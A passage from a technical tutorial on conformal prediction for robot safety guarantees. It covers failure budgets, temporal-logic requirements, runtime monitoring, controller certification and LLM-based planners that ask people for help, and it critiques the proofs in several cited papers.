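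Their central lemma states that the true probability of a violation at step τ, given the robot's position, is at most β_τ. This can be false for an individual estimate. Suppose the true probability is 0.002 and L = 8,000. The count B then averages 16, but in about 47% of draws it is 15 or lower, which makes β_τ smaller than 0.002. The proof fails because it takes a level from the calibration scores and then applies the coverage theorem, which requires a level fixed in advance.

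### Levels chosen after looking at the data

The requirement to fix α in advance applies to every use of conformal prediction. Suppose an operator has nineteen calibration scores and prefers a 95% set, but will settle for 90% if the 95% threshold is above 0.5 m, and that 5% of all errors exceed 0.5 m. Whenever the operator keeps the 95% level, the threshold is at most 0.5 m, so the miss rate is at least 5%, and it averages 9.75%. This happens because the operator keeps the 95% level only when the calibration draw gives a small threshold, which covers fewer errors. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares choosing α after inspecting the data to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

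A weaker guarantee still holds if the operator builds the sets from e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1. Gauthier and colleagues use the ratio of the new score to the average of all the scores, including the new one. With these e-values, the level α̃ can be chosen after looking at the data, and the miss probability given α̃, divided by α̃, is still at most 1 on average. For the nineteen pedestrian errors from the split conformal example, the e-value method gives a radius of 4.18 m at the 10% level, compared with 0.45 m from the ordinary threshold. At the 5% level, its radius is infinite. The loss of precision is large for this score and so little data, although Gauthier and colleagues describe it as generally slight.

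The e-value guarantee alone does not improve a proof with a fixed failure index. If the operator never chooses a level above 0.10, the guarantee bounds the miss probability by 0.10. Ordinary conformal sets give the same bound, because every set at a lower level contains the 0.10 set.

### Whether the reallocated bound holds

The lemma's error would not matter much if it were the only problem. If the robot's position is independent of the L runs and p is the true probability of a violation, the average of β_τ is (1 + Lp)/(1 + L), which is at least p. The failure probability of the whole run is at most the sum of the average violation probabilities, so β_τ would only need to be high enough on average.

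Wang and Ning assert that the position is independent of the second part of the data, but this holds only for the first step, because the robot's later plans depend on earlier charges, which came from that same part. The thresholds have a similar problem because they come from the first part, and the planner reads them off at levels that depend on positions it chose using that part. With thousands of calibration runs these dependencies are probably weak, but the proof does not bound them.

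More data would not fix another weakness. The method assumes that forecast errors are independent draws from one distribution, so a person who walks fast is no harder to predict than one who stands still. Here is an invented example in which this fails, with two steps and a total allowance of 0.10, initially split equally:

- In half of the runs, the robot passes close to people at step 1. The charge is 0.05, and 0.05 remains for step 2.
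- In the other half, nobody is near at step 1. The charge is practically zero, and 0.10 remains for step 2. But people arrive in a hurry at step 2, and all the large forecast errors at that step occur in these runs.

The threshold at level 0.10 allows a miss in 10% of all runs, which means 20% of the runs with hurried people. If every miss leads to contact, the total failure probability is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125, which exceeds the allowed 0.10. With the fixed split, it would be 0.075. Reallocation fails here because it gives a smaller margin to the runs that need a larger one. Wang and Ning propose weighting the calibration data when errors depend on the state, but computing the weights requires knowing how the distributions differ.

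Their simulations showed no breach of the limit when calibration and test runs had the same distribution. The table gives the results for a simulated quadcopter among three moving obstacles, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 test runs.

| Method | Average cost | Runs without a collision | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal split | 17.321 | 98.8% | 0.022 s |
| Stamouli and colleagues | 15.794 | 98.7% | 0.487 s |
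| Feedback, equal division of the remainder | 15.356 | 98.2% | 0.027 s |
| Feedback, optimised division | 7.189 | 96.3% | 0.038 s |

Feedback alone reduced the cost by 11.34% compared with the fixed split, and optimising the split raised the reduction to 58.50%. The optimised version had 37 collisions instead of 12, so it used much more of the allowance but stayed below the limit of 50. Slack in the union bound may have hidden any gap in the proof. On recordings of real pedestrians, where independent errors are less plausible, the optimised version cut the cost from 38.58 to 20.81, but Wang and Ning do not report collision rates for that test.

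Most of the gain seems to come from optimising the division at the start of the run, before there is anything to feed back. In a test with a simulated car at α = 0.20, the average cost was 15.13 for feedback with equal division, 5.06 when the division was optimised only at the start, and 2.89 when it was optimised at every step.

An engineer can keep much of this flexibility without reusing calibration data. A routine could use the scene at the start of a run and a provisional threshold from the training data to choose weights for the fifty steps. The engineer applies this routine to the opening scene of every calibration run, takes each run's largest weighted error as its score, and calibrates once. The weights are then part of the score function, which can depend on the input in any way as long as the engineer fixes the routine before looking at the calibration scores.

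### Runs that end early, late or never

As with the union bound, a guarantee for 50 steps also covers a robot that stops sooner for any reason, including a forecast that looks dangerous. But the calibration scores have to cover the same 50 steps. If the robot usually reached the far end after 20 steps during calibration and the cameras stopped then, the scores leave out later errors. Those scores would still be valid for a new run that ends by the same rule, but a more cautious planner that takes 45 steps would face 25 steps that most recordings don't cover. As long as people ignore the robot, the operator can solve this by filming the corridor for all 50 steps, even if the robot arrives sooner.

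A loop that may run forever has no useful bound of this kind. If each step misses with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss is 4.9% after 50 steps, 50% after 693 and 99% after about 4,600. A larger threshold only slows this growth unless it covers every possible error.

If the loop has no cap but always ends eventually, the operator can still calibrate on whole runs of varying length, provided that new runs end by the same rule. Some recordings may stop before the run does. Discarding those runs would bias the scores, since long runs have more chances of a large error, but the operator can instead give each of them an infinite score. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold stays finite as long as no more than 49 runs have incomplete recordings.

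## Prove requirements written in temporal logic

An engineer can check "the robot touches nobody" one step at a time. "The robot reaches the dock within 50 steps" is different, because only the whole run makes it true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements of both kinds. For the warehouse robot, a suitable formula is

φ = G_[0,50] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F_[0,50] (g ≤ 0.6)

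where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, g is the distance to the dock and ∧ means "and". G means "always" and F means "eventually", over the steps in the brackets. The formula requires the robot to stay at least 0.5 m from everyone for 50 steps and to come within 0.6 m of the dock at some point during them. STL also has "or", "not" and "until".

Every formula has a robustness value ρ. If ρ is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if ρ is negative, the run violates it. A few rules determine it:

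- For a basic condition (a predicate) such as d ≥ 0.5, ρ is the margin, d − 0.5.
- "And" takes the smaller value of its parts, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over its steps, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Here is an invented run, with the formula shortened to five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person, d | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
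| d − 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Distance to dock, g | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 − g | −3.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The "always" part has robustness 0.3, from step 3, and the "eventually" part has robustness 0.4, from step 5, so the whole formula has robustness 0.3. If the deadline were one step earlier, the formula's robustness would be −0.4.

A robustness of 0.3 means that the run would still satisfy the formula if every person had stood up to 0.29 m closer at every step. The value also depends on how the engineer scales the parts of the formula. Robustness can never exceed 0.6 in this formula, however far the robot stays from people, because g cannot be negative.

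Postconditions in the union-bound logic describe only the final state, but a proof can use two extra variables to track robustness during the run. One stores the smallest value of d − 0.5 so far, and the other stores the largest value of 0.6 − g so far. The postcondition then requires both to be positive.

### Calibrate the robustness or the states

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give two ways to put a conformal guarantee on a formula. The direct method calibrates the robustness itself:

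1. For each calibration run, compute the robustness of the predicted run and of the actual run. The score is the predicted value minus the actual one, so it is high when the forecast was too optimistic.
2. Compute the threshold C from these scores at level α.
3. For a new run, the actual robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus C, with probability at least 1−α.

The indirect method builds prediction sets for the future states. For each predicate at each step, it takes the worst value in the prediction set, then combines these values with the usual rules. If every set contains the true state, the result is a lower bound on the actual robustness.

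If the table above is a forecast and the robot follows its planned path exactly, only the people's positions are uncertain. With a threshold of 0.22 m, the direct method gives a lower bound on robustness of 0.3 − 0.22 = 0.08 m, so the run passes. With prediction sets of radii 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50 m, the indirect method gives a worst-case margin of 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 m at step 3, so the run fails the check. The indirect method is stricter here because it allows for a large error at the closest approach, whereas the direct method counts only errors that change the final robustness.

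The indirect bound can also be the larger one. If the closest approach came at step 1 with the same 0.3 m margin and people were far away afterwards, the indirect bound would be 0.3 − 0.10 = 0.20, but the direct bound would still be 0.08 because the direct method subtracts the same C from every run.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) adds an intermediate version that calibrates the predicates' margins. It also replaces the separate thresholds Lindemann and colleagues used for each step with a score for the whole run. The table assumes 50 steps and α = 0.05.

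| | Direct | Indirect, by predicate | Indirect, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a run | Error in the predicted robustness | Largest scaled error in any predicate's margin | Largest scaled error in any state |
| Runs for a finite threshold | 19 | 19 | 19, or 999 with separate thresholds |
| After a change of formula | Recompute the scores | Keep the threshold if the predicates and steps are the same | Keep the threshold if the states and steps are the same |
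| What a failed check reveals | Only that the predicted robustness is too low | The predicate and step that cause the failure | The predicate and step that cause the failure |

Recomputing the scores requires no new recordings, and none of the three methods requires a new predictor. The difference between the methods matters more when an engineer chooses the formula after seeing the results. For example, if a run fails with a distance of 0.5 m, the engineer may try 0.4 m. The state sets cover both formulas. With the direct method, keeping the best of three formulas triples the error bound, just as keeping the best of three score functions does.

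The same caution applies to formulas learned from data. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) are part of the research on learning formulas from recorded runs. Verifying such a formula with the direct method requires runs that were not used to learn it.

### How errors add through the connectives

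If every state set contains the true state, each predicate's worst-case margin over its set is a valid lower bound on its true margin. Taking minimums and maximums of these bounds, as the formula requires, gives a valid lower bound for the whole formula. The guarantee depends only on the sets containing the true states, so a formula with 200 predicates has the same failure index as a formula with one.

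When the operator calibrates the parts of a requirement separately, their failure indices add. For example, calibrating the "always" part at α = 0.03 and the "eventually" part at 0.02 gives the conjunction a failure index of 0.05. The indices also add across the steps of an "always" if each step has a separate guarantee.

For "or", the index depends on when the engineer picks the part to rely on. Suppose the robot may finish at either of two docks, and each dock has its own threshold at level 0.05. If the proof always relies on the first dock, the index is 0.05. If it relies on whichever dock has a positive lower bound in the current run, a miss on either can produce a false result, so the index is 0.10. "Eventually" works the same way, with one alternative per step.

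Negation turns a lower bound into an upper bound, which a one-sided score does not provide. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this by rewriting formulas so that no negation remains. For example, "if a person is within 1 m, the speed is at most 0.5 m/s" becomes "every person is more than 1 m away, or the speed is at most 0.5 m/s". A direct monitor that must also report when a violation is certain needs a second threshold for errors in the other direction, with its own error allowance.

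The time bounds in a formula determine how long the recordings must be. "At every step up to 50, if a person is within 1 m, the robot is clear again within 5 steps" requires 55 steps, because the robot may meet someone at step 50. An "always" with no time limit would require infinitely long recordings. Two systems can behave identically for 50 steps and differ at step 51, so you can't distinguish them with any number of 50-step runs. Lindemann and colleagues write both of their driving requirements with an infinite interval, but their method assumes bounded formulas, so the guarantee can only apply to truncated versions. Extending the guarantee beyond the time limit requires a deterministic argument, for instance that a docked robot has cut power to its wheels and cannot move again.

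### Verify a system before deployment

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, look for the starting conditions under which a simulated system satisfies a formula. The user supplies a distribution over parameters, such as the initial position and speed, and the parameters fully determine each simulation. The procedure for one region of the parameter space is as follows:

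1. Draw parameters from the region, simulate a run for each and compute its robustness.
2. Use half of the runs to fit a surrogate model, which predicts the robustness from the parameters without a simulation.
3. Compute a conformal threshold q from the surrogate's absolute errors on the other half.
4. Find the surrogate's smallest and largest predictions in the region. If the smallest minus q is positive, label the region safe. If the largest plus q is negative, label it unsafe. Otherwise, split the region and repeat with each part.

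With a 95% target and 100 simulations per region, the algorithm divided the parameter spaces like this:

| System | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 88.72% | 11.28% | 0.00% |
| Lane keeping with a learned controller | 77.23% | 21.97% | 0.80% |
| F-16 pulling up | 43.52% | 56.09% | 0.40% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 3.91% | 96.09% | 0.00% |

The percentages are shares of the parameter space's volume, not probabilities of success. In the last case, Qin and colleagues found that the labels matched a dense grid of simulations less closely than in the other cases. They suspect that the surrogate fitted the many negative values and missed the positive ones.

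They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas with only 10 simulations per region, and labelled the whole space safe for patients who ate three or more meals a day. The published algorithm cannot support that result at the 95% level. It leaves five runs for calibration, and a 95% threshold would have to be the sixth smallest of five scores, so the algorithm sets it to infinity. Five scores can support a confidence level of at most 5/6, or about 83%.

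Qin and colleagues choose which regions to label safe after seeing the calibration errors, which is a problem in the larger experiments too. They combine these regions and claim that a random parameter from the combined region satisfies the formula with probability at least 95%. If 10% of the parameters in a region lead to a violation, the region can still be labelled safe by chance. With 50 calibration runs, the threshold is the second-largest error, so this can happen only if at most one of the 50 runs violates the formula, which has a probability of about 3.4%. Among 300 such regions, up to ten would be expected to be wrongly labelled safe, and the failure rate in those ten is 10%.

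Fresh simulations can fix this. After the algorithm finishes, the engineer draws new parameters from the combined safe region and simulates them. If 59 simulations produce no violation, the failure rate in that region is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such direct statistical tests may need fewer simulations than their method. The surrogate's advantage is that it maps safe and unsafe conditions.

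### Monitor a run in progress

A runtime monitor combines the steps observed so far with a forecast of the rest, and passes the run if the lower bound on robustness is positive. Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The formula required the altitude to stay at or above 750 for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs, 100 test runs and α = 0.05, and made every check at step 230.

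The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates. With separate thresholds for 200 steps, each step has a level of 0.00025, so even with 5,680 runs each threshold is the largest recorded error.

In the driving simulator CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues had 200 calibration runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers, too few for the indirect method. The direct bound held in 95 of 100 test runs under each controller when the requirement was to stay within a set distance of the lane's centre. When the requirement was to return towards the centre after drifting away, the bound held in 98 runs under one controller and 92 under the other. The result of 92 is compatible with the 95% target, given the noise from a single calibration set and only 100 test runs.

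Their theorem states that if the predicted robustness exceeds C, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1−α. The coverage argument only bounds the probability that a run both passes this test and violates the formula, so the violation rate among passing runs can exceed α. For example, if 10% of runs pass and α is 5%, half of the passing runs could violate the formula.

The experiments do not settle this either. In the F-16 test, Lindemann and colleagues report that "if the run passes, it satisfies the formula" was true for all 100 runs, but the statement is automatically true for any run that does not pass. To bound the failure rate among passing runs, the operator can use the training data to fix a cut-off for the predicted robustness, then count violations only among calibration runs above it.

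### One check or a check at every step

The guarantee for step 230 covers only a check at that step, and a monitor that checks repeatedly has more chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks each run five times at α = 0.05 and permanently passes the run once any lower bound is positive. If 25% of runs violate the formula and each check gives a positive bound to a different fifth of them, each check is wrong on 5% of all runs, which its guarantee allows, but the monitor passes every violating run.

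Using one score for the whole run takes less data than dividing α among the checks. The score is the largest ratio, over all checks, of the prediction error (predicted minus actual robustness) to the typical error at that check. The resulting lower bounds on robustness all hold at once with probability at least 1−α, so the operator may act on any of them.

Repeated checks do not weaken the guarantee if the robot continues only while every check passes. A run that violates the formula without raising an alarm must have passed the first check, so the guarantee for that check alone bounds the probability of such a run. This works only if every check concerns the same formula for the whole run. If each check covers only the next five steps, different checks cover different steps, and all of them have to be right.

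When an alarm stops the robot, the rest of the run no longer resembles the calibration runs. The bound on violations before the first alarm still holds, because the monitor does not affect the run until then, but the stopping manoeuvre needs a separate proof.

A check can be tied to an event instead of a fixed step number. Lindemann and colleagues used step 273 for one car and step 190 for the other because the cars were then at about the same place in the bend. An engineer could instead check when the car reaches the middle of the bend, provided that the same rule picks the step in every calibration run.

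### When the deployed system differs from the recordings

Zhao and colleagues extend the monitor to a system whose runs come from a slightly different distribution than the calibration runs, such as a real robot after calibration in a simulator. They assume a known bound on the difference between the two distributions. One measure they use is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

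For this measure, their formula reduces to ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level. If the total variation distance is at most ε, the engineer calibrates at α − ε. A miss then has probability at most α − ε under the old distribution, and the shift can add at most ε. The threshold is finite only if ε is smaller than α. With separate thresholds for H steps, ε would have to be smaller than α/H, which is 0.001 for the warehouse robot.

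In the F-16 example, the standard deviation of the altitude noise grew from 3 to 3.5 feet. With ε = 0.142 and α = 0.20, the calibration level was 0.058, and the threshold moved from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 scores. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the 80% target only with this correction. Both indirect versions were conservative enough to reach it without the correction.

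The 0.142 measures the shift in the scores. Their theorem starts from a bound on the shift in whole runs, which is sufficient but can be far larger than necessary. In the example, the noise is independent at each of about 106 steps, and small differences at every step add up to make the two kinds of run easy to tell apart. The total variation distance between whole runs is about 0.74, well above the method's limit of 0.20.

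A bound on the scores is enough for the proof. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated this bound from 800 runs of the original system and 800 of the shifted one. An engineer with 800 runs of the deployed system could calibrate on those instead, so the correction is more useful when the bound comes from knowledge of the system. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same direct score to a logic that also describes spatial relations.

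### Synthesise a controller

A monitor checks an existing plan, whereas Yu, Zhao and colleagues compute a plan that satisfies the formula for every position in the prediction sets (*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, 2023). They calibrate one scaled score over all steps and agents. With 50 steps, three agents and α = 0.05, this needs 19 calibration runs, compared with 2,999 for separate thresholds for each step and agent.

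The planner solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1:

1. Each predicate at each step gets a variable that may be 1 only if the predicate is true for every position in the prediction set.
2. Each "and" gets a variable that may be 1 only if all its parts are 1. For "or", one part is enough. "Always" and "eventually" are treated as "and" and "or" over the steps.
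3. The program searches for control inputs that make the variable for the whole formula equal to 1.

In the five-step example, the planner would compute a shortfall of 0.05 m at step 3. A path that passes 0.9 m from the predicted position instead of 0.8 m gives a lower bound of 0.05 and satisfies the formula.

Earlier planners subtracted a margin from each step's constraint. Doing the same to the robustness of the whole formula would mean subtracting the largest radius, 0.50 m, no matter where it occurs. The original plan would then have a bound of −0.20 instead of −0.05, and the planner would take a wider detour than it needs. Yu and colleagues avoid this by finding the worst case for each predicate separately. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that each predicate's margin is a convex, differentiable function of the other agents' positions, and they replace the inner search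 for the worst position with equations that characterise it.

If the program has a solution, the open-loop plan satisfies the formula whenever the good event occurs, so the failure index is α. Having no solution doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the prediction sets may be too large.

Replanning is harder for a temporal formula than for a safety distance because the controller cannot drop the constraints of past steps. What happened in those steps may still affect whether the run satisfies the formula. Yu and colleagues use observed values for past steps and updated prediction sets for future ones. Their closed-loop controller guarantees, with high probability, that a plan continues to exist and that the run satisfies the formula. They demonstrate the framework on temperature control and robot motion planning.

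Yu and colleagues make the usual assumption that the other agents' behaviour does not depend on the robot. This is false for some tasks that STL can express, such as "within 50 steps, hand the parcel to a person", which succeeds only if the person responds to the robot.

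## Certify a fixed controller in its own closed loop

When people react to the robot, its path depends on the size of its prediction sets, and the size required for coverage depends on its path. Suppose a larger radius makes the robot swerve more widely, which startles people, so that when the planner uses radius q, covering 95% of runs requires a radius of 0.40 + 0.5q metres. The operator first records runs with no margin and gets a radius of 0.40 m. Once the planner uses 0.40 m, however, 95% coverage requires 0.60 m. The operator records again and updates to 0.60 m, but coverage then requires 0.70 m. With further updates the radius approaches 0.80 m, but each radius is too small for the controller that uses it because it was computed from the previous controller's data.

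Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, call it a logical deadlock. Binny and Dixit showed, in simulations where the agents avoid each other, that old data can make the sets either far too large or far too small. They calibrated once, on runs without margins, and then deployed controllers with margins. With two agents, one of which used a margin, 0.3% of predictions missed, against a target of 15%. That agent was so cautious that the two sometimes blocked each other, and it reached its goal without a collision in only 90.5% of runs. With three agents, all using margins, 40.4% of predictions missed, against a target of 10%.

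Binny and Dixit's remedy is to repeat the cycle of recording, calibrating and deploying until the radius stops changing. They prove that the cycle converges if each round shrinks differences in the radius. The corridor example meets this condition because a 1 m change in the radius changes the next threshold by only 0.5 m. But as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the proof does not establish coverage after each update. The condition is also hard to check. In the three-agent test, the radii seemed to settle after four rounds, then started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

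Any radius that is large enough for the behaviour it causes is acceptable, so the operator doesn't need the radius to converge. In the corridor example, a planner that uses 1.00 m needs only 0.90 m. The operator just has to keep the radius at 1.00 m and show that it is large enough.

### Freeze the controller and count failures

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix everything that affects the robot's behaviour, including the learned models, the thresholds, the planner, its fallback and the rule that ends a run. The robot may still adapt during a run if it starts every run from the same settings.
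2. Fix the number N of certification runs.
3. Draw N independent starts from the conditions in which the robot will work, run the frozen loop from each, and count the failures, k.
4. Compute an upper limit on the failure rate from N and k.

A failure can be any event that the operator can observe in a run, such as contact with a person. Counting the runs in which some prediction set missed gives the premise for the good-event rule. The operator can instead count contacts, which gives the final result directly without using prediction sets.

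With independent starts, k follows a binomial distribution. The exact upper limit, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the failure rate p that solves

Pr[Binomial(N, p) ≤ k] = δ.

If all N runs fail, the limit is 1. The limit is below the true failure rate only if k is so small that, at the true rate, the probability of k or fewer failures is less than δ. The probability of observing any such k is also less than δ, so the limit is at least the true rate with confidence at least 1−δ.

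With no failures, the equation becomes (1−p)^N = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/N). For N = 2,995 and δ = 0.05, the limit is just under 0.001. The table shows how many runs the operator needs for 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to certify | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

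The first column matches the calibration set sizes for 95% confidence because both come from the same binomial condition. With 1,000 runs, the operator can certify a failure probability of 0.05 even if 38 runs fail.

A robot that meets the requirement may still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. Restarting the count after each failure makes the test worthless, because even a robot that fails in 10% of runs will eventually produce 59 clean runs in a row, after about 5,000 runs on average. Repairing the robot and testing it again on fresh runs is legitimate, but each attempt is another chance to pass a bad controller, so ten attempts at δ = 0.05 each need a total allowance of 0.5.

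Certification plays the same role in the union bound as calibration does. A controller that passes has a failure rate of at most p, except with probability δ. Over M later runs, the failure index is δ + M·p. The index is an average over starts, so p does not bound the failure probability from a particular start, such as one on a crowded morning.

### A test with safety filters

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tried this on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches (*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*). The car's normal controller drives ahead and ignores both vehicles. A learned safety policy tries to keep the car safe, and a learned value function estimates how far from failure that policy can keep it. A safety filter switches to the safety policy when the estimate for the next state, minus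 a conformal threshold, is zero or less.

Tabbara and colleagues computed the threshold from 10,000 states recorded with a filter that subtracted nothing. The calibrated filter switches earlier, so it encounters different states. They acknowledge this shift and therefore add a second phase that tests the finished filter from new starting states.

Each version ran for 50 trials, with the threshold set at α = 0.06. The normal controller alone had a violation, meaning a collision or leaving the road, in 46% of trials. Five separately trained filters reduced this to 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. An ensemble that followed the most optimistic of the five calibrated filters at each step had violations in 4%.

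The filter with the highest violation rate, 22%, also had the largest threshold. Tabbara and colleagues think it switched to the safe policy so early that the policy had to act in states it had rarely seen in training. If so, the larger margin made the car less safe. But a large threshold is also a sign of a poor value function, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Fifty trials are too few to certify a low violation rate. With 95% confidence, the upper limit on the violation rate is 12.1% for the ensemble, which had two violations, and 9.1% for the best single filter, which had one. Even with no violations, the limit would have been 5.8%.

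The theorem for the second phase is wrong as stated. It gives the probability of a safe run a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution after k failures in N runs, but the controller is frozen, so this probability is a fixed, unknown number. If a controller never fails, its probability of a safe run is 1 and k is always 0, yet for N = 50 the theorem implies a 5% chance that this probability is below 94.2%.

The error comes from setting α to (k+1)/(N+1) after counting the failures. The Beta law for realised coverage requires a rank fixed in advance and a threshold that varies between calibration sets. Here the threshold is fixed at the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, so the rank depends on how many runs fail.

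The figures are right as confidence limits, because the 5th percentile of Beta(N−k, k+1) is exactly one minus the Clopper–Pearson limit. For the ensemble, the correct statement is that at least 87.9% of runs are safe, with 95% confidence over the draw of the certification runs. A Bayesian could defend the original wording only with an unusual prior that favours controllers that nearly always fail.

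### Agree until the first miss

Evidence from a frozen controller applies only to the threshold it ran with. Sometimes an engineer can instead collect calibration runs that don't depend on the threshold. In this reference program, an expert supplies the correct answer at every step and the robot acts on it, whatever its prediction set would have been. The reference runs are exchangeable with one another, so a whole-run score gives a threshold at which a new reference run contains a miss with probability at most α.

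The deployed program has no expert and acts on its prediction sets. Suppose it does exactly what the reference program would do as long as every set so far has contained the correct answer. Then its probability of a miss during the run is also at most α.

To prove this, imagine running both programs from the same start and with the same random numbers, including those that determine how people react. Then:

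1. Before the first step, both runs have the same history.
2. If the histories are the same at step t, both programs see the same input and compute the same prediction set, and the correct answer is the same.
3. If the set contains that answer, both programs take the same action, so the histories are still the same at step t+1.
4. If the set does not contain it, both runs have their first miss at step t.

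So either both runs first miss at the same step, or neither misses. Sharing random numbers doesn't change how either program behaves on its own, so both programs have the same probability of a miss. If avoiding a miss is enough for success, the failure index is α.

The bound holds however people react to the robot, because they see the same behaviour from both programs until the first miss. Any run with a miss already counts as a failure in the bound, whatever the robot does afterwards. Cryptographers use the same kind of argument to compare two programs that are "identical until bad".

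### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies this argument to robots that take their plans from an LLM. At each step, the LLM proposes four actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM then assigns a probability to each option, and those that meet the conformal threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks a person to choose.

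The score for a run is one minus the lowest probability that the LLM gave to the correct option at any step. At each step of a calibration run, all of the robot's earlier actions were correct. The same is true of the deployed robot as long as its prediction sets contain the correct option, because either that option is the only one in the set or the person picks it.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In 50 trials, the plan was right in 76% and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, the figures were 41% and 38%. But the robot asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so the guarantee applies to the robot and the person together. A useless LLM could also meet the target, since its prediction sets would contain every option and the robot would always ask.

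When a task has several correct actions, the proof needs a rule for choosing among them. If someone wants a soda and both a Coke and a Sprite are on the table, either will do, but the choice affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues define the reference as the program that always takes the most probable correct option. The person must follow the same rule, so the robot lists the options in order of probability and asks for the first correct one. If the Sprite is lower on the list and the person picks it because they prefer it, the run leaves the reference path and the proof no longer applies, even though the Sprite is also correct. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same step-by-step definition of the reference for teams of robots.

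*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) calibrates on prompts that contain the correct decisions made so far, and again uses the lowest score over the steps.

### Language models that write the requirement

More recent work uses LLMs to translate a user's plain-English request into a temporal-logic formula. A proof about the formula applies to the request only if the translation is correct, so the probability of a wrong translation has to be added to the failure index.

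*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions into linear temporal logic, which is similar to STL but uses statements that are true or false instead of measured quantities. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes "eventually, the robot has picked up the red box and, eventually, it is in storage and has put the box down". The LLM builds the formula one symbol at a time, and each prompt includes the formula so far. The prompts are therefore dependent, and one wrong symbol changes every later prompt. Calibration prompts contain the correct partial formula, so the prompts in a new translation have the same distribution only while every earlier symbol is correct, which is what the agreement argument needs.

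The method measures confidence by querying the LLM several times with the same question and recording how often each answer occurs. If the prediction set has more than one symbol, a second LLM produces a set, and the method keeps only the symbols in both. If several symbols remain, the user chooses one. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that 99% of translations were correct in one setting, with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. In another comparison, adding the second LLM cut the share of formulas that required user intervention at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

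A calibration run's score uses the lowest frequency that either LLM gave to a correct symbol, so one threshold makes both LLMs' sets correct together. The proof therefore doesn't need the second LLM to be reliable, though it does need the user to be.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, remove the user's choice as well. Their method translates the whole instruction at once, gives the result a suspicion score, and then either accepts the formula or abstains. The threshold is the highest one for which

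(accepted wrong formulas in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the method can accept up to 49 wrong formulas. It guarantees that a new instruction leads to an accepted, wrong formula with probability at most α. Because this probability is over all instructions, up to a quarter of the accepted formulas could be wrong if the method accepts only 20% of instructions.

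How often the method can accept a formula depends on how well its suspicion score separates wrong formulas from right ones. If an LLM gets 30% of formulas wrong and α = 0.05, the method could accept 75% of formulas with a perfect score but only 17% with an uninformative one. It gets one signal by translating the formula back into English and comparing the result with the instruction, and another by checking whether repeated translations agree. On STL formulas, each signal alone ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a right one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 87% on a spatial logic.

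### Where the two programs part company

For the warehouse robot, the agreement condition fails at the first step. A reference program that knows where people will be can pass them at b metres. The deployed planner keeps b + q metres from each predicted position, so it takes a different path even when every prediction set is correct, and people react to that path. Ren and colleagues' robots avoid this because they choose from a short list of actions, and a correct set and a correct answer always lead to the same action the reference program would take.

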